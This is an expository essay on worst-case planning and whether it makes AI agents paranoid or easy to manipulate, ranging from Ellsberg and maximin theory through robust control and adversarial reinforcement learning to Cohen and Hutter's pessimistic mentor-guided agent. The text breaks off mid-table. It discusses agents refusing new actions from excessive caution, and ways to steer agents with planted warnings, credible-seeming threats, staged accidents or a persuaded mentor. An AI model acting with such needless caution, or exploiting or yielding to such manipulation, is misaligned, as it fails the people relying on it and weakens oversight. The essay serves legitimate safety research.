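# Can planning for the worst case make an AI paranoid or easy to manipulate?

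## What planning against the worst case means, and how it could go wrong

Worst-case planning is a rule for making decisions when no one knows how likely the outcomes are. The planner works out how badly each option could go and chooses the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call the rule maximin because it maximises a minimum. The statistician Abraham Wald defended a version of it in 1950, economists and philosophers have argued over it since, and some proposals for safe artificial intelligence now rely on it. Its appeal is that a machine that always checks what could go wrong should be slow to risk things its owners cannot do without.

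An AI that plans for the worst case might attend to little else. It might act on far-fetched fears, give in to threats that aren't credible, or follow anyone who brings it bad news. How serious this danger is depends largely on which bad cases the AI considers.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 90 balls in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion the player does not know. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the player must choose between a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red and one that pays $100 if it is black. The player then chooses between two more bets on the same urn, one that pays $100 if the ball is red or yellow and one that pays $100 if it is black or yellow.

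People very often choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. No set of probabilities is consistent with both choices. Someone who prefers the bet on red must think red is more likely than black. But both bets in the second case pay on yellow, so someone who prefers "black or yellow" must think black is more likely than red. Ellsberg asked people informally and ran no controlled experiment, so his numbers are weak evidence. He was impressed that many thoughtful people kept to their choices after he pointed out the conflict, including the statistician L. J. Savage, whose choices violated his own axioms of rational choice.

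Ellsberg argued that the player reacts to the quality of the information as well as to the odds. He used the word "ambiguity" for uncertainty to which the decision-maker attaches no single probability. Economists also speak of Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who drew a similar distinction in 1921. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown odds when nothing else favours the known ones.

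The simplest form of maximin does not explain the choices. Each of the four bets pays $0 at worst, so a player who compared only the worst payoffs would be indifferent among them. But the player knows that exactly a third of the balls are red and that between 0 and 60 are black. The 61 possible urns make up the player's hypothesis set, the hypotheses over which a planner takes the worst case.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this idea into a general rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, proposed that the planner work out the expected utility of each act under every probability distribution in a set C, note the lowest figure, and choose the act whose lowest figure is highest. In symbols, the planner picks the act f that maximises

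min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where u measures how good an outcome is and E_P is the average under distribution P. Applied to the urn, with dollars standing in for utility, the rule gives these values:

| $100 if the ball is | No black balls | 30 black balls | 60 black balls | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | $33 | $33 | $33 | $33 |
| black | $0 | $33 | $67 | $0 |
| red or yellow | $100 | $67 | $33 | $33 |
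| black or yellow | $67 | $67 | $67 | $67 |

Choosing by the last column gives the common choices of red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". An expected-utility planner who sees no reason to favour black over yellow can use the column for 30 black balls, and is indifferent between the two bets in each pair.

The planners disagree only mildly when one is indifferent between the bets, but changing the prizes can make them choose differently. Suppose the bet on black now pays $150. The expected-utility planner values it at $50, against $33 for red, and takes it. The worst-case planner still values it at $0, because the urn may hold no black balls, and would refuse it at any prize. Now suppose the player looks at fifty of the sixty balls that could be black or yellow and counts 25 of each. The urn must then hold between 25 and 35 black balls, which raises the lowest value of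 the bet on black to about $42. The worst-case planner switches to black because the evidence has narrowed its hypothesis set, without any change in its rule for choosing.

### What the theorem leaves open

Gilboa and Schmeidler listed five conditions on a person's preferences and proved that anyone who meets all five behaves exactly as if following the rule with some utility scale and some closed, convex set of distributions. Three of the conditions are standard. The fourth weakens the usual independence axiom, requiring only that mixing each of two acts with the same sure outcome never reverses the preference between them. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, lets the planner value hedging. A bet on black alone and a bet on yellow alone each have a lowest value of $0, but a player who tosses a fair coin to choose between them has a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Gilboa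 and Schmeidler needed a sixth condition, which only rules out indifference between all acts, to show that the preferences fix the set C uniquely.

The theorem shows that worst-case planning is a coherent way to choose. The rule lies between two familiar ones. If C contains a single distribution, the planner maximises ordinary expected utility, and if C contains every possible distribution, it compares acts only by their worst outcomes, however unlikely those are.

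The five conditions do not determine which hypotheses belong in C. A player who suspects that the person running the game repaints the balls meets them just as well as a player who has never thought of it. The pessimism level, which sets how large C is, also has to come from somewhere else. (Robust control, a tradition in engineering and economics, has a softer version in which an imagined adversary may distort the planner's model but is penalized for each distortion.) People who call worst-case planning paranoid are therefore usually objecting to a particular way of choosing the hypotheses in C.

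### Why a designer might want it

Wald called the same idea, applied to losses, the minimax solution. He thought it generally reasonable when the experimenter has no prior distribution or does not know it. A designer of AI systems may well be in that position, because the system will meet situations nobody foresaw, and any probabilities its makers assign to them may be little better than guesses.

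The rule gives up some opportunities in exchange for a minimum average result. The planner chooses the plan whose lowest average across the set of distributions is as high as possible. If the true distribution is in the set, the plan's average result can't fall below that minimum, even if the planner doesn't know which distribution is true.

The guarantee applies only to averages, so a single draw can still go badly, and the player who bets on red loses two times in three. It also holds only if the set contains the truth, so a cautious designer has a reason to enlarge the set. Each added hypothesis makes the guarantee cover more situations, but it can also lower the guaranteed minimum, and a strange hypothesis can change what the planner does. I expect most of the trouble with worst-case planning to start from this trade-off.

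An engineer can also use worst cases without building a machine that acts on them. A cryptographer designing a scheme for private messages assumes that an eavesdropper reads everything the two parties send. She does not believe this about most messages, and she sends her own mail like anyone else. She assumes it because a scheme that survives the worst case also works in every milder one, and if no scheme survives, she learns that privacy needs some further protection. An agent that acts on the worst case would assume an eavesdropper in every decision, including whether to send a message at all. Only agents of this kind are at issue here, since the cryptographer uses her pessimistic assumption to design the product and not to govern its daily behavior.

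### Harsanyi's flight and Rawls's answer

The best-known objection to maximin comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that the principle leads to absurd decisions. In his example, a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or fly to Chicago for an interesting, well-paid one. The worst outcome of staying is the dull job, while the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so under maximin the New Yorker should stay. This would be true however safe flying became, because maximin doesn't take the chance of a crash into account.

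Suppose the dull job is worth 10, the good job 100, and death minus one million. If the chance of a crash is one in a million, the flight has an expected value of about 99, and an expected-utility planner boards the plane. So does a planner who uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and considers no crash probability above one in a million. If that planner considers probabilities up to one in 10,000, the flight's lowest expected value drops to about zero and the planner stays at home. The full absurdity arises only if the planner's set of probabilities includes a certain crash, but with stakes this lopsided, a much smaller exaggeration of the risk also keeps the planner at home.

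Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin in an argument about justice. Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they would hold in it, and argued that they should choose as if an enemy would assign their places. Yet Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, agreed that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". He gave an example in which one option yields either 0 or n, and the other yields either 1/n or 1. Maximin favours the second option for every n, so at n = 1,000 the planner gives up a chance of 1,000 to guarantee at least a thousandth.

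Rawls answered that the rule becomes plausible when a situation has three features. First, the chooser has no estimates of how likely the outcomes are, or only very insecure ones. Second, the chooser cares little for anything above the minimum that maximin secures. Third, the rejected options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept. The flight to Chicago has only the third feature, because airlines' safety records give fairly reliable odds and the New Yorker cares a great deal about the better job.

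Harsanyi rejected maximin even for a chooser who has no idea of the likelihoods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he held that such a chooser should treat the possibilities as equally probable and maximise expected utility. The reply on Rawls's behalf is that people shouldn't rely on made-up odds when everything is at stake and the choice can't be repeated or renegotiated, and that people who insure their houses show no irrational fear of risk. That seems right, but distrust of equal odds does not by itself lead to maximin. As Hubin observed in *Minimizing Maximin* (1980), decision theorists have proposed many different strategies for choosing in ignorance.

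Rawls's features give a rough test of when an AI system should plan for the worst case. Doing so seems sensible when the system always has a tolerable fallback, such as handing a decision to a person, and when a mistake could be irreversible. It seems much less sensible when the fallback itself has serious drawbacks, or when good statistics exist that the rule would ignore.

### Three suspected faults

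A worst-case planner may give too much weight to sceptical scenarios, hypotheses on which its ordinary evidence misleads it. For example, an agent deciding whether to delete an old backup might have a log that lists a newer copy as intact. But an intruder might have forged the log, in which case the old backup is the only one left. A perfect forgery looks exactly like a genuine log, so the evidence is equally probable under both hypotheses, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. The agent therefore can't remove the forgery from its hypothesis set by rereading the log, whereas Ellsberg's player can shrink the set by looking at some balls.

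Paranoid behaviour here means acting on a bad hypothesis far more than the evidence warrants. To demonstrate it, one would need an agent that gives up something of real value to guard against the forgery, has no evidence that favours forgery, and would act differently if its designer removed the hypothesis from the set. Merely mentioning the possibility would not demonstrate paranoia, nor would stopping work after finding signs of a break-in.

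A worst-case planner might also yield to Pascal-style threats, which are barely credible but involve harm so large that it outweighs its low probability. They are named after Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands money and threatens some enormous harm if he does not get it. Expected-utility planners are vulnerable too. If such a planner gives the threat one chance in a billion, a threatened loss of $10 billion has an expected cost of $10, which is more than a demand for $5. A planner that ignores likelihoods is easier to exploit. If it considers it possible that the stranger will do as he says and that payment would stop him, it will pay the $5 to avoid a threatened loss of only $6.

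Strong evidence of this fault would be an agent that refuses a small threat but gives in to a larger one when only the claimed harm has changed. Giving in is not enough evidence by itself, since paying a credible extortionist can be sensible. For a formal design, the equivalent evidence would be a derivation showing that its rule requires payment even when the threat has almost no credibility.

The remaining suspicion concerns planted evidence, which is information that an interested party supplies to change the agent's choice. For example, the player who has counted 25 black balls prefers the $150 bet on black. Someone who would profit from a bet on red could, with little effort, spread a rumour that the count was a trick and the urn holds no black balls. If the player accepts this as a possibility, the lowest value of the bet on black falls from $42 to $0, and the player goes back to red.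 An expected-utility planner who gave the rumour a 10 per cent chance of being true would still value the bet on black at $45 and keep it.

An agent is manipulable if another party can easily change its behaviour by altering which bad hypotheses it considers. A test for this has to include true warnings as well as false ones, because an agent that ignored all bad news would pass a test made only of false warnings but would be useless as a cautious planner. The agent is at fault if it responds to a false warning from a source with a stake in the outcome about as strongly as it does to a well-supported warning.

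When an agent's decision rule is formally specified, a proof can trace any of these faults to that rule. This is harder with a language-model agent (a language model that reads outside material and acts through tools), because nobody wrote down its decision rule. Such an agent might obey a planted warning because its training rewarded deference to warnings, or because it misread the page. An experiment can therefore show that the agent acts paranoid or is easy to manipulate without showing that worst-case planning is the cause.

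## Robust control: when a controller's pessimism has a breaking point

For decades, engineers have built machines that plan for bad cases. An autopilot acts on a mathematical model of the craft it steers, and the model is always somewhat wrong. Robust control is the branch of engineering that designs controllers to work tolerably well despite such errors. Economists later borrowed it to study people who distrust their own forecasts. In its simplest form, the designer sets the controller's pessimism with a single number, so mathematicians can work out exactly what happens as that number rises. The controller guards more and more heavily against bad luck until the number passes a critical value, beyond which the controller has no basis for choosing an action.

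### A game against an imagined adversary

In *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, the economists Hansen and Sargent (2004) present robust control as a game between two players. The controller starts from one model, which it treats as a good approximation, and tries to keep its losses low. An imagined adversary distorts the model to raise those losses, but incurs a penalty that grows with the distortion. The adversary is only a device for finding the modelling errors that would do the most damage, so nobody has to believe it exists. A heavy penalty keeps the distortion small, so the controller behaves almost normally, while a light penalty leads it to prepare for much worse.

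A single steering decision is enough to see how this works. A boat is x metres to one side of its course. The autopilot moves it by u metres, and then a gust moves it by another w metres. The cost is

R·u² + S(x + u + w)²,

where R is the price of steering and S is the price of ending up off course. In the autopilot's original model the gust is random and follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance Σ. In the game the adversary picks the gust and pays w²/(θΣ) for it. The pessimism level is θ, and a higher θ makes gusts cheaper for the adversary.

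The controller moves first. The adversary then faces a boat x + u metres off course, and its best gust is θΣS/(1 − θΣS) times that distance, provided that θΣS is below 1. Adding this gust to the cost and subtracting the penalty leaves

R·u² + [S/(1 − θΣS)]·(x + u)².

This is the cost of an ordinary steering problem with no gust, except that S/(1 − θΣS) has taken the place of S. The pessimistic autopilot steers as if ending up off course were more expensive than it is. With R, S and Σ all equal to 1, its best move is to steer x/(2 − θ) back towards the course. That is x/2 at θ = 0, 2x/3 at θ = 0.5 and 10x/11 at θ = 0.9. For a boat 10 metres off course, the figures are:

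| Pessimism level θ | Correction | Gust the adversary picks | Average cost if the original model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 m | 0 m | 51 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 m | 3.3 m | 57 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 m | 8.2 m | 84 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 m | 9.8 m | 99 |

A typical gust in the original model is about one metre, but at θ = 0.9 the autopilot prepares for one of eight metres. If the original model is right, the autopilot's loss is about two thirds higher than necessary. If there are good grounds for that model, preparing for such a large gust is paranoid, even though the calculation still works.

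The calculation fails when θ is above 1. A larger gust then always adds more to the cost than to the adversary's penalty, so the adversary can raise the cost without limit whatever the controller does. Every option has an infinite worst-case cost, and the rule can't rank them. The mathematician Peter Whittle called this collapse "neurotic breakdown". At exactly θ = 1, the cost stays finite only if the controller steers the whole way back.

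### The same behaviour without an adversary

A controller can arrive at the same steering by being averse to risk. Whittle, in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, a paper from 1981 that its publisher put online in 2016, replaced the average cost with a criterion that gives extra weight to expensive outcomes. For a random cost C, and with θ positive for a risk-averse controller, the criterion is

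(2/θ)·log E[exp(θC/2)].

When θ is small, this is roughly the average cost plus θ/4 times its variance, so the controller penalizes unpredictable costs as well as high ones.

The two methods agree because of the shape of the bell curve, which gives a gust w a probability density proportional to exp(−w²/(2Σ)). Multiplying that by exp(θC/2) produces the exponential of θ/2 times the quantity in the game, cost minus penalty. Because the exponent is quadratic in w, its average over all gusts is proportional to its peak, and the peak is at the adversary's chosen gust. A controller that averages over random gusts in this way picks the same correction as one that fears a single malicious gust. Hansen and Sargent explain that the equivalence also holds over many steps, given linear dynamics, quadratic costs and bell-curve noise. (They use θ for the penalty, so theirs is the reciprocal of the one in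 the boat example.)

The same breakdown occurs in this version, starting at exactly θΣS = 1. Stanford's lecture slides *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* include the proof and a longer example with a chain of linked variables. In that example, raising θ from 0 to 1.25 increased the average cost from 0.320 to 0.335 and reduced its standard deviation from 0.387 to 0.354. Raising θ further to 2 increased the average to 0.386 but reduced the standard deviation only to 0.348.

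Neurotic breakdown can happen only if costs can grow without limit. If the boat could never be more than a kilometre off course, the criterion could not exceed the cost of being a kilometre off. A very large θ would then turn the autopilot into a plain worst-case planner, which might behave absurdly but would still have finite costs to compare.

The critical value also depends on who moves first. If the adversary must commit to a gust before the autopilot steers, the autopilot can partly cancel it, which makes large gusts less useful to the adversary. The critical θ is then (1/Σ)(1/S + 1/R), which is 2 in the boat example. Some lecture notes on Whittle's theory give this larger value. Below θ = 1 both orders lead to the same correction, but at θ = 1.5 the adversary commits to a 30-metre gust and the autopilot steers 20 metres against it, twice the distance back to its course. In the table,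 the controller moves first. That order is realistic for a machine that must act before it learns how its model is wrong, and it matches the risk-averse version.

### Pessimistic controllers can be bold

The autopilot steers harder as it becomes more pessimistic. Vitale (2013), in *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents*, found something similar in two economic models. A risk-averse central bank adjusted interest rates more aggressively than a risk-neutral one, and inflation varied less as a result. A risk-averse monopolist produced more, because the extra output made its future profits steadier, though lower. Pessimism may therefore not make an AI do less. Its effect depends on which actions limit the damage in the bad case, and those may be drastic.

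Pessimism can also be hard to recognise from behaviour. Hansen and Sargent modelled a consumer who doubts his own income forecasts, using numbers fitted to American data from after the Second World War. His doubts make him save more, so his consumption drifts upwards over time, whereas without them his expected consumption would stay level. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* describes such a person as forecasting with probabilities he "deliberately tilts against himself". Yet a consumer without doubts would save in exactly the same way if he were slightly more patient, valuing the next period's welfare at 0.9995 of the present's instead of 0.9971. An observer could tell the two apart by the prices they put on risky assets, but not by their savings. It is similarly hard to tell from an AI's caution in one kind of task whether it is paranoid, since that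 caution may have several explanations.

### How much pessimism the data allow

The designer must still choose θ, and the form of the penalty suggests a way. In *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002) measured distortion by relative entropy, which is the average log likelihood ratio of the distorted model to the original when the distorted model is true. For a shift of w in the boat's average gust, this equals w²/(2Σ), which explains the form of the penalty. They showed that for any cap on entropy, there is a penalty that leads to the same decisions. A cap defines a set of hypotheses, so robust control becomes a case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule. Low entropy also means that data would take a long time to reveal the distortion.

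Working with Evan Anderson, Hansen and Sargent turned this connection into a procedure for setting θ. The modeller picks a trial value of θ and computes the adversary's worst-case model. A computer generates many artificial data sets, each as long as the real one, half from the original model and half from the worst-case model. For each data set, the modeller uses the likelihood ratio to guess which model produced it. The share of wrong guesses is the detection-error probability. It is 50 per cent when the two models are identical and falls towards zero as θ rises and the models become more different. The modeller raises θ until this probability drops to a chosen floor, commonly 10 or 20 per cent. The controller then guards only against models that are hard to distinguish from the original with the available data. Kasa, another economist who uses these games, likewise limits the actions of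 what he calls the "evil agent" to prevent excessive pessimism.

Suppose the boat's autopilot has records of 100 earlier trips, each starting 10 metres off course. With a floor of 10 per cent, the adversary may shift the average gust by only about 26 centimetres. That corresponds to a θ of about 0.05, and the autopilot steers back 5.13 metres instead of 5. Records of 10,000 trips would limit the shift to less than 3 centimetres. An average gust of eight metres would be obvious in either set of records.

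No floor on detection-error probability excludes a sceptical scenario such as the perfectly forged log, because that probability stays at 50 per cent however long the log is. Robust control largely avoids the problem by staying close to one trusted model. In the version by Hansen and colleagues, the adversary can't make anything happen within a finite time that has zero probability under the trusted model. An agent whose trusted model ruled out forgery would never worry about it, which protects the agent from paranoia but leaves it exposed to real forgers.

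### Learning from the worst case

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, the rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A robust Markov decision process has a set P of possible transition probabilities instead of a single table of them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the problem as using the maxmin rule to choose a policy, or way of choosing actions, with P as the hypothesis set. Most designers include in P every table within some distance of an estimated one. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) objects that this is mathematically convenient but gives the designer little control over which alternatives count as plausible.

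Some methods plan for the worst possible outcome instead of the worst possible model. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Heger in which this seems wise. Leaving aside a later reward that both policies receive, one policy returns 311 on average but may return as little as 44, while the other always returns 310. Maximin selects the second policy, which lowers the average return by 1 but avoids a possible shortfall of 266.

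Heger's learning rule, however, stores a value for each action in each state and changes it only when experience points to a lower one. A single bad outcome therefore lowers the value for good, no matter how rare that outcome is. Someone could manipulate such a system into permanently avoiding an action by staging one accident.

In 2003 Gaskett tested this rule in a simulated world with a cliff, where chance affected the result of each move. According to García and Fernández, he found that the rule's extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. He proposed a compromise that values the future at (1 − β) times the value of the best next action plus β times the value of the worst. With β at 0.5, the system was still about as pessimistic as Heger's, but it sometimes reached the goal, which Heger's did not.

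Pessimism can also build up from step to step. A system that expects tampering with its observations may consider every state that could have produced what it sees, and rate each action by its lowest value across those states. Pessimistic Q-learning uses this minimum both to choose actions and to compute the targets it learns from, so each estimate is based on later estimates that are already too low. If every step took off 10 per cent, a reward ten steps away would keep 35 per cent of its value. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) proposes a version that uses the minimum to choose actions but learns from ordinary targets.

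### Training against an attacker

In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, the adversary is a second learning system that learns to disrupt the first while the first learns to cope. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of a related kind of training in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. They trained simulated robots on four movement tasks, once normally and once against the strongest adversary, which could slightly alter what the robots observed. They then tested both sets of robots without interference and under six kinds of attack.

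| Task | Normal return: ordinary training | Normal return: adversarial training | Worst return under attack: ordinary training | Worst return under attack: adversarial training | Break-even share of attacked runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 | 52% |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 | 73% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 | 74% |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 | 44% |

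Adversarial training cut the robots' returns under normal conditions by 32 to 72 per cent, but it also made them much harder to manipulate. When their observations were slightly altered, the ordinarily trained Ant's return fell from 5,381 to −3,107, while the adversarially trained Ant's return barely fell. Worst-case training can therefore protect a system against false observations, at least when the designer knows what form the tampering will take.

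The last column, calculated from the other averages, gives the share of runs that would have to meet the worst attack before adversarial training produced a better average return. On these figures, the training raises the average return only if attacks are very common, but Li and colleagues remark that strong attacks are comparatively rare in real applications. A designer might still want the protection if one successful attack could do irreversible harm, which average returns do not capture.

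Li and colleagues attribute the lost performance to the learning process, not the worst-case objective. If the adversary can make only changes too small to alter which action is best, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy against the adversary, so a perfect learner would lose no performance. But real learners improve in small steps, and the strongest adversaries create many places where a learner gets stuck with a policy that is hard to attack but performs poorly. Adjusting the adversary's strength during training gave consistently better results than always using the strongest one. A system can therefore become too cautious even if its objective does not require caution.

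Other work from 2026 also tries to restrain the adversary. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the attack at every state so that the task remains worth attempting. If a robot could get a reward of 100 normally and 20 under the worst attack, a setting that preserves half the difference would keep at least 60 achievable. Training with intermediate settings produced policies that withstood a wide range of attacks and kept their normal performance, and it worked better than training with attacks of fixed strength. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, train on many simulated versions of the robot's physics and give more weight to those in which the current policy does badly, without relying only on the worst. They report better results than earlier robust methods, including under physics outside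 the training range.

An adversary that is too weak causes the opposite problem. A policy may look robust only because it hasn't been tested properly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) describes a stricter test, which freezes the finished policy and trains a new adversary solely to defeat it.

Excessive caution also appears in systems that face no adversary. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) studies safety critics, which estimate how much harm an action will eventually cause. Some designers deliberately bias these estimates upwards. With a simulated robot arm, the biased critic led to less reward than a standard one (−1.5 against 2.0) and slightly more harm (3.9 against 3.2), although the results varied widely. In a driving task, the bias more than tripled the error in how the estimated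 harm changed from place to place, which a learner needs to know to work out which way to turn. When Bethell and colleagues concentrated the bias on actions whose harm was both uncertain and above average, the robot arm's reward rose to 3.9, with about as much harm as under the standard critic.

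## The pessimistic learner that avoids whatever has never happened

A robust controller starts from a model that its designers trust, and its imagined adversary stays close to that model. A machine that learns about the world as it acts has no such model. For this situation, Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised worst-case planner meant to avoid catastrophes nobody had thought to describe to it. The agent is reluctant to cause almost anything for the first time, because it takes seriously the hypothesis that the new event would end all reward forever, even though no evidence favours that hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter intended this behaviour, which looks like paranoia.

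### How the agent chooses

The agent acts, receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and acts again. It has a list of world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. Each model starts with a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. After every step the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to what just happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. This is Bayes' rule. The agent then goes through these steps:

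1. It ranks the world-models by weight.
2. It takes models from the top of the ranking until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. These models are its hypothesis set.
3. It applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule to this set, with expected future reward as the measure, and selects a policy. Cohen and Hutter call that policy's lowest figure the pessimistic value.
4. It either follows this policy for one step or lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor can be a person or a program that the designers already trust.

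An agent with pessimism level β = 0.95 plans for the worst case among a set of models that covers 95 per cent of its belief. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer usually builds this set around an estimate, but here it comes from the agent's own beliefs, so it can change after every observation.

To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world-model at random, in proportion to the weights, and one model of how the mentor behaves. It calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers whenever its pessimistic value is zero, because no plan is then sure to earn anything under every model in the set.

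### What Cohen and Hutter proved

With probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. The proof relies on every model in the hypothesis set eventually predicting correctly what follows from the agent's actual actions. If the mentor could do much better, some models with lasting weight would imply this, so the agent would keep asking for help and learn how well the mentor's actions turn out.

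Despite its pessimism, the agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails only ½. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β.

These results assume that the true world is among the agent's world-models, that the mentor's real policy is among its mentor-models, and that real rewards always exceed some positive minimum. Cohen and Hutter regard the first assumption as harmless if the list of world-models contains every world that a program could simulate. But no practical machine can work through such a list, and a shorter one may leave out the true world. The results also hold only in the limit, with no indication of how long the agent takes to get there.

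The safety result concerns an event E, which can be anything that a program could recognise from the history up to and including the latest action. "The agent has just deleted the last copy of a file" would qualify. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent will never in its lifetime be the first to cause E, with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w).

Here w is the true world's initial weight, and c is a positive constant that tends to be smaller for events that take longer to describe. As β approaches 1, so does the probability. If the mentor never causes E either, E probably never happens.

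The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. They only have to assume that a program could recognise it within the computing limits they set for the world-models. That assumption might fail for slow disasters. For example, E could be taking an action that will probably kill people in ten years, and recognising that might require more computation than the limits allow.

### An imaginary world that ends when something new happens

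The proof uses an invented world-model, μ_E, that matches the true world μ exactly until E happens and gives zero reward from then on.

Before E happens, the two models predict every observation equally well. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so their weights stay in the same proportion, c, however much the agent sees. Like the perfectly forged log, the invented model μ_E is a sceptical scenario that the agent can't rule out by watching more carefully. If β is high enough, μ_E stays in the hypothesis set. The worst-case value of every plan that begins by causing E is then zero, so the agent either chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

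The argument can fail only if a run of misleading observations lowers the weight of the true model, because the weight of μ_E then falls too and μ_E may drop out of the set. The chance that the true model's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most one in a hundred, and likewise for any other fraction. This bound gives the formula above.

Some made-up numbers show how much pessimism the guarantee can require. Suppose the true world starts with 1 per cent of the weight and μ_E with a thousandth of that. To keep the chance of failure below 5 per cent, the designers must set β to at least 0.9999995. The agent will then consider every hypothesis it gives more than one chance in two million. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could take all the actions at first, so that the agent starts with far more weight on the true world. If that raised the true world's weight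 from 1 to 90 per cent, the agent would have to consider only hypotheses with more than about one chance in 22,000.

An agent like this would sometimes behave very oddly. Suppose E is the event that the agent takes its millionth action. Every action available at that moment causes E, so if μ_E is in the hypothesis set, every plan has a worst-case value of zero and the agent hands over to the mentor. A person who stopped work at a round number for fear that the world would end would seem paranoid, but the agent loses little by doing so. The mentor acts, a positive reward disproves μ_E, and the agent carries on. Cohen and Hutter proved that the pessimistic value falls to zero only finitely often.

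### When the same fear is a defect

Five years earlier, Leike and Hutter (2015) had shown in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a similar hypothesis can ruin an agent. They studied AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world and maximises expected reward rather than planning for the worst case. They proved that the choice of AIXI's prior, the weights it starts with, matters a great deal, though many researchers had hoped it would hardly matter.

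They picked an arbitrary computable policy π and built a prior that puts much of its weight on one kind of world. That world behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They called that outcome "hell" and the prior dogmatic. While the agent follows π, the hellish world and the ordinary mixture of worlds predict the same observations, so the agent's belief in hell doesn't change.

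The hellish world and the ordinary mixture are weighted in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number chosen by whoever builds the prior. With ε = 0.1, hell has about 91 per cent of the weight. Departing from π is then worth at most about 0.09, even if it would earn the maximum reward of 1 under the ordinary mixture. The agent will therefore stick to π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.1. It could earn 0.11 forever in a world where a different action would earn 1. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves the result with a construction even closer to μ_E, in which every possible world has a twin that behaves the same way while the agent follows π but sends it to hell if it does anything else.

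Cohen and Hutter's safety guarantee relies on the same kind of twin. An expected-value maximiser such as AIXI obeys the threat of hell only if it is nearly convinced the threat is real, which takes a deliberately bad or very unlucky prior. A pessimist is more exposed to the problem because it only has to believe in the twin enough to keep it in its hypothesis set. Ordinary priors give some weight to a twin for every simple event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will always have many such fears.

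The mentor makes these fears tolerable by exploring for the pessimist. An agent with a dogmatic prior never tests its belief in hell, because testing it would mean departing from π. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that even with an ordinary prior, a Bayesian agent eventually decides that further exploration isn't worthwhile. When the pessimist's mentor causes E and a positive reward follows, μ_E loses all its weight at once, because it had predicted zero reward with certainty. The pessimist also keeps asking as long as it thinks the mentor might do much better, so a good mentor's methods eventually get tried.

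The two papers also judge their agents by different standards. Leike and Hutter asked whether AIXI gets as much reward as it could, and an agent stuck on an arbitrary policy may not. Cohen and Hutter wanted an agent that avoids unprecedented harm, and they accepted that it would avoid unprecedented benefits too. The same reluctance to try new things can be safe or harmful, depending largely on whether the mentor has set good precedents.

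An outsider can exploit this dependence, because the theorem protects against E only until E has happened. If the outsider persuades the mentor to cause E once, perhaps in circumstances where it does no harm, the guarantee no longer covers E. Safety therefore depends partly on the mentor's judgement, which the proof assumes is sound.

### How little evidence can change its mind

The guarantee concerns events that have never happened, but a pessimist can also overreact to ordinary evidence. The following example illustrates the planning rule alone and leaves out the mentor.

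Suppose an agent has three world-models and must choose between a familiar action and a new one.

| World-model | Weight | Value of the new action | Value of the old action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.03 | 0 | 0.6 |

At β = 0.85, model A alone covers enough of the agent's belief, so the agent ignores B and C, values the new action at 0.9, and takes it. An expected-value maximiser values the action at 0.824 and also takes it.

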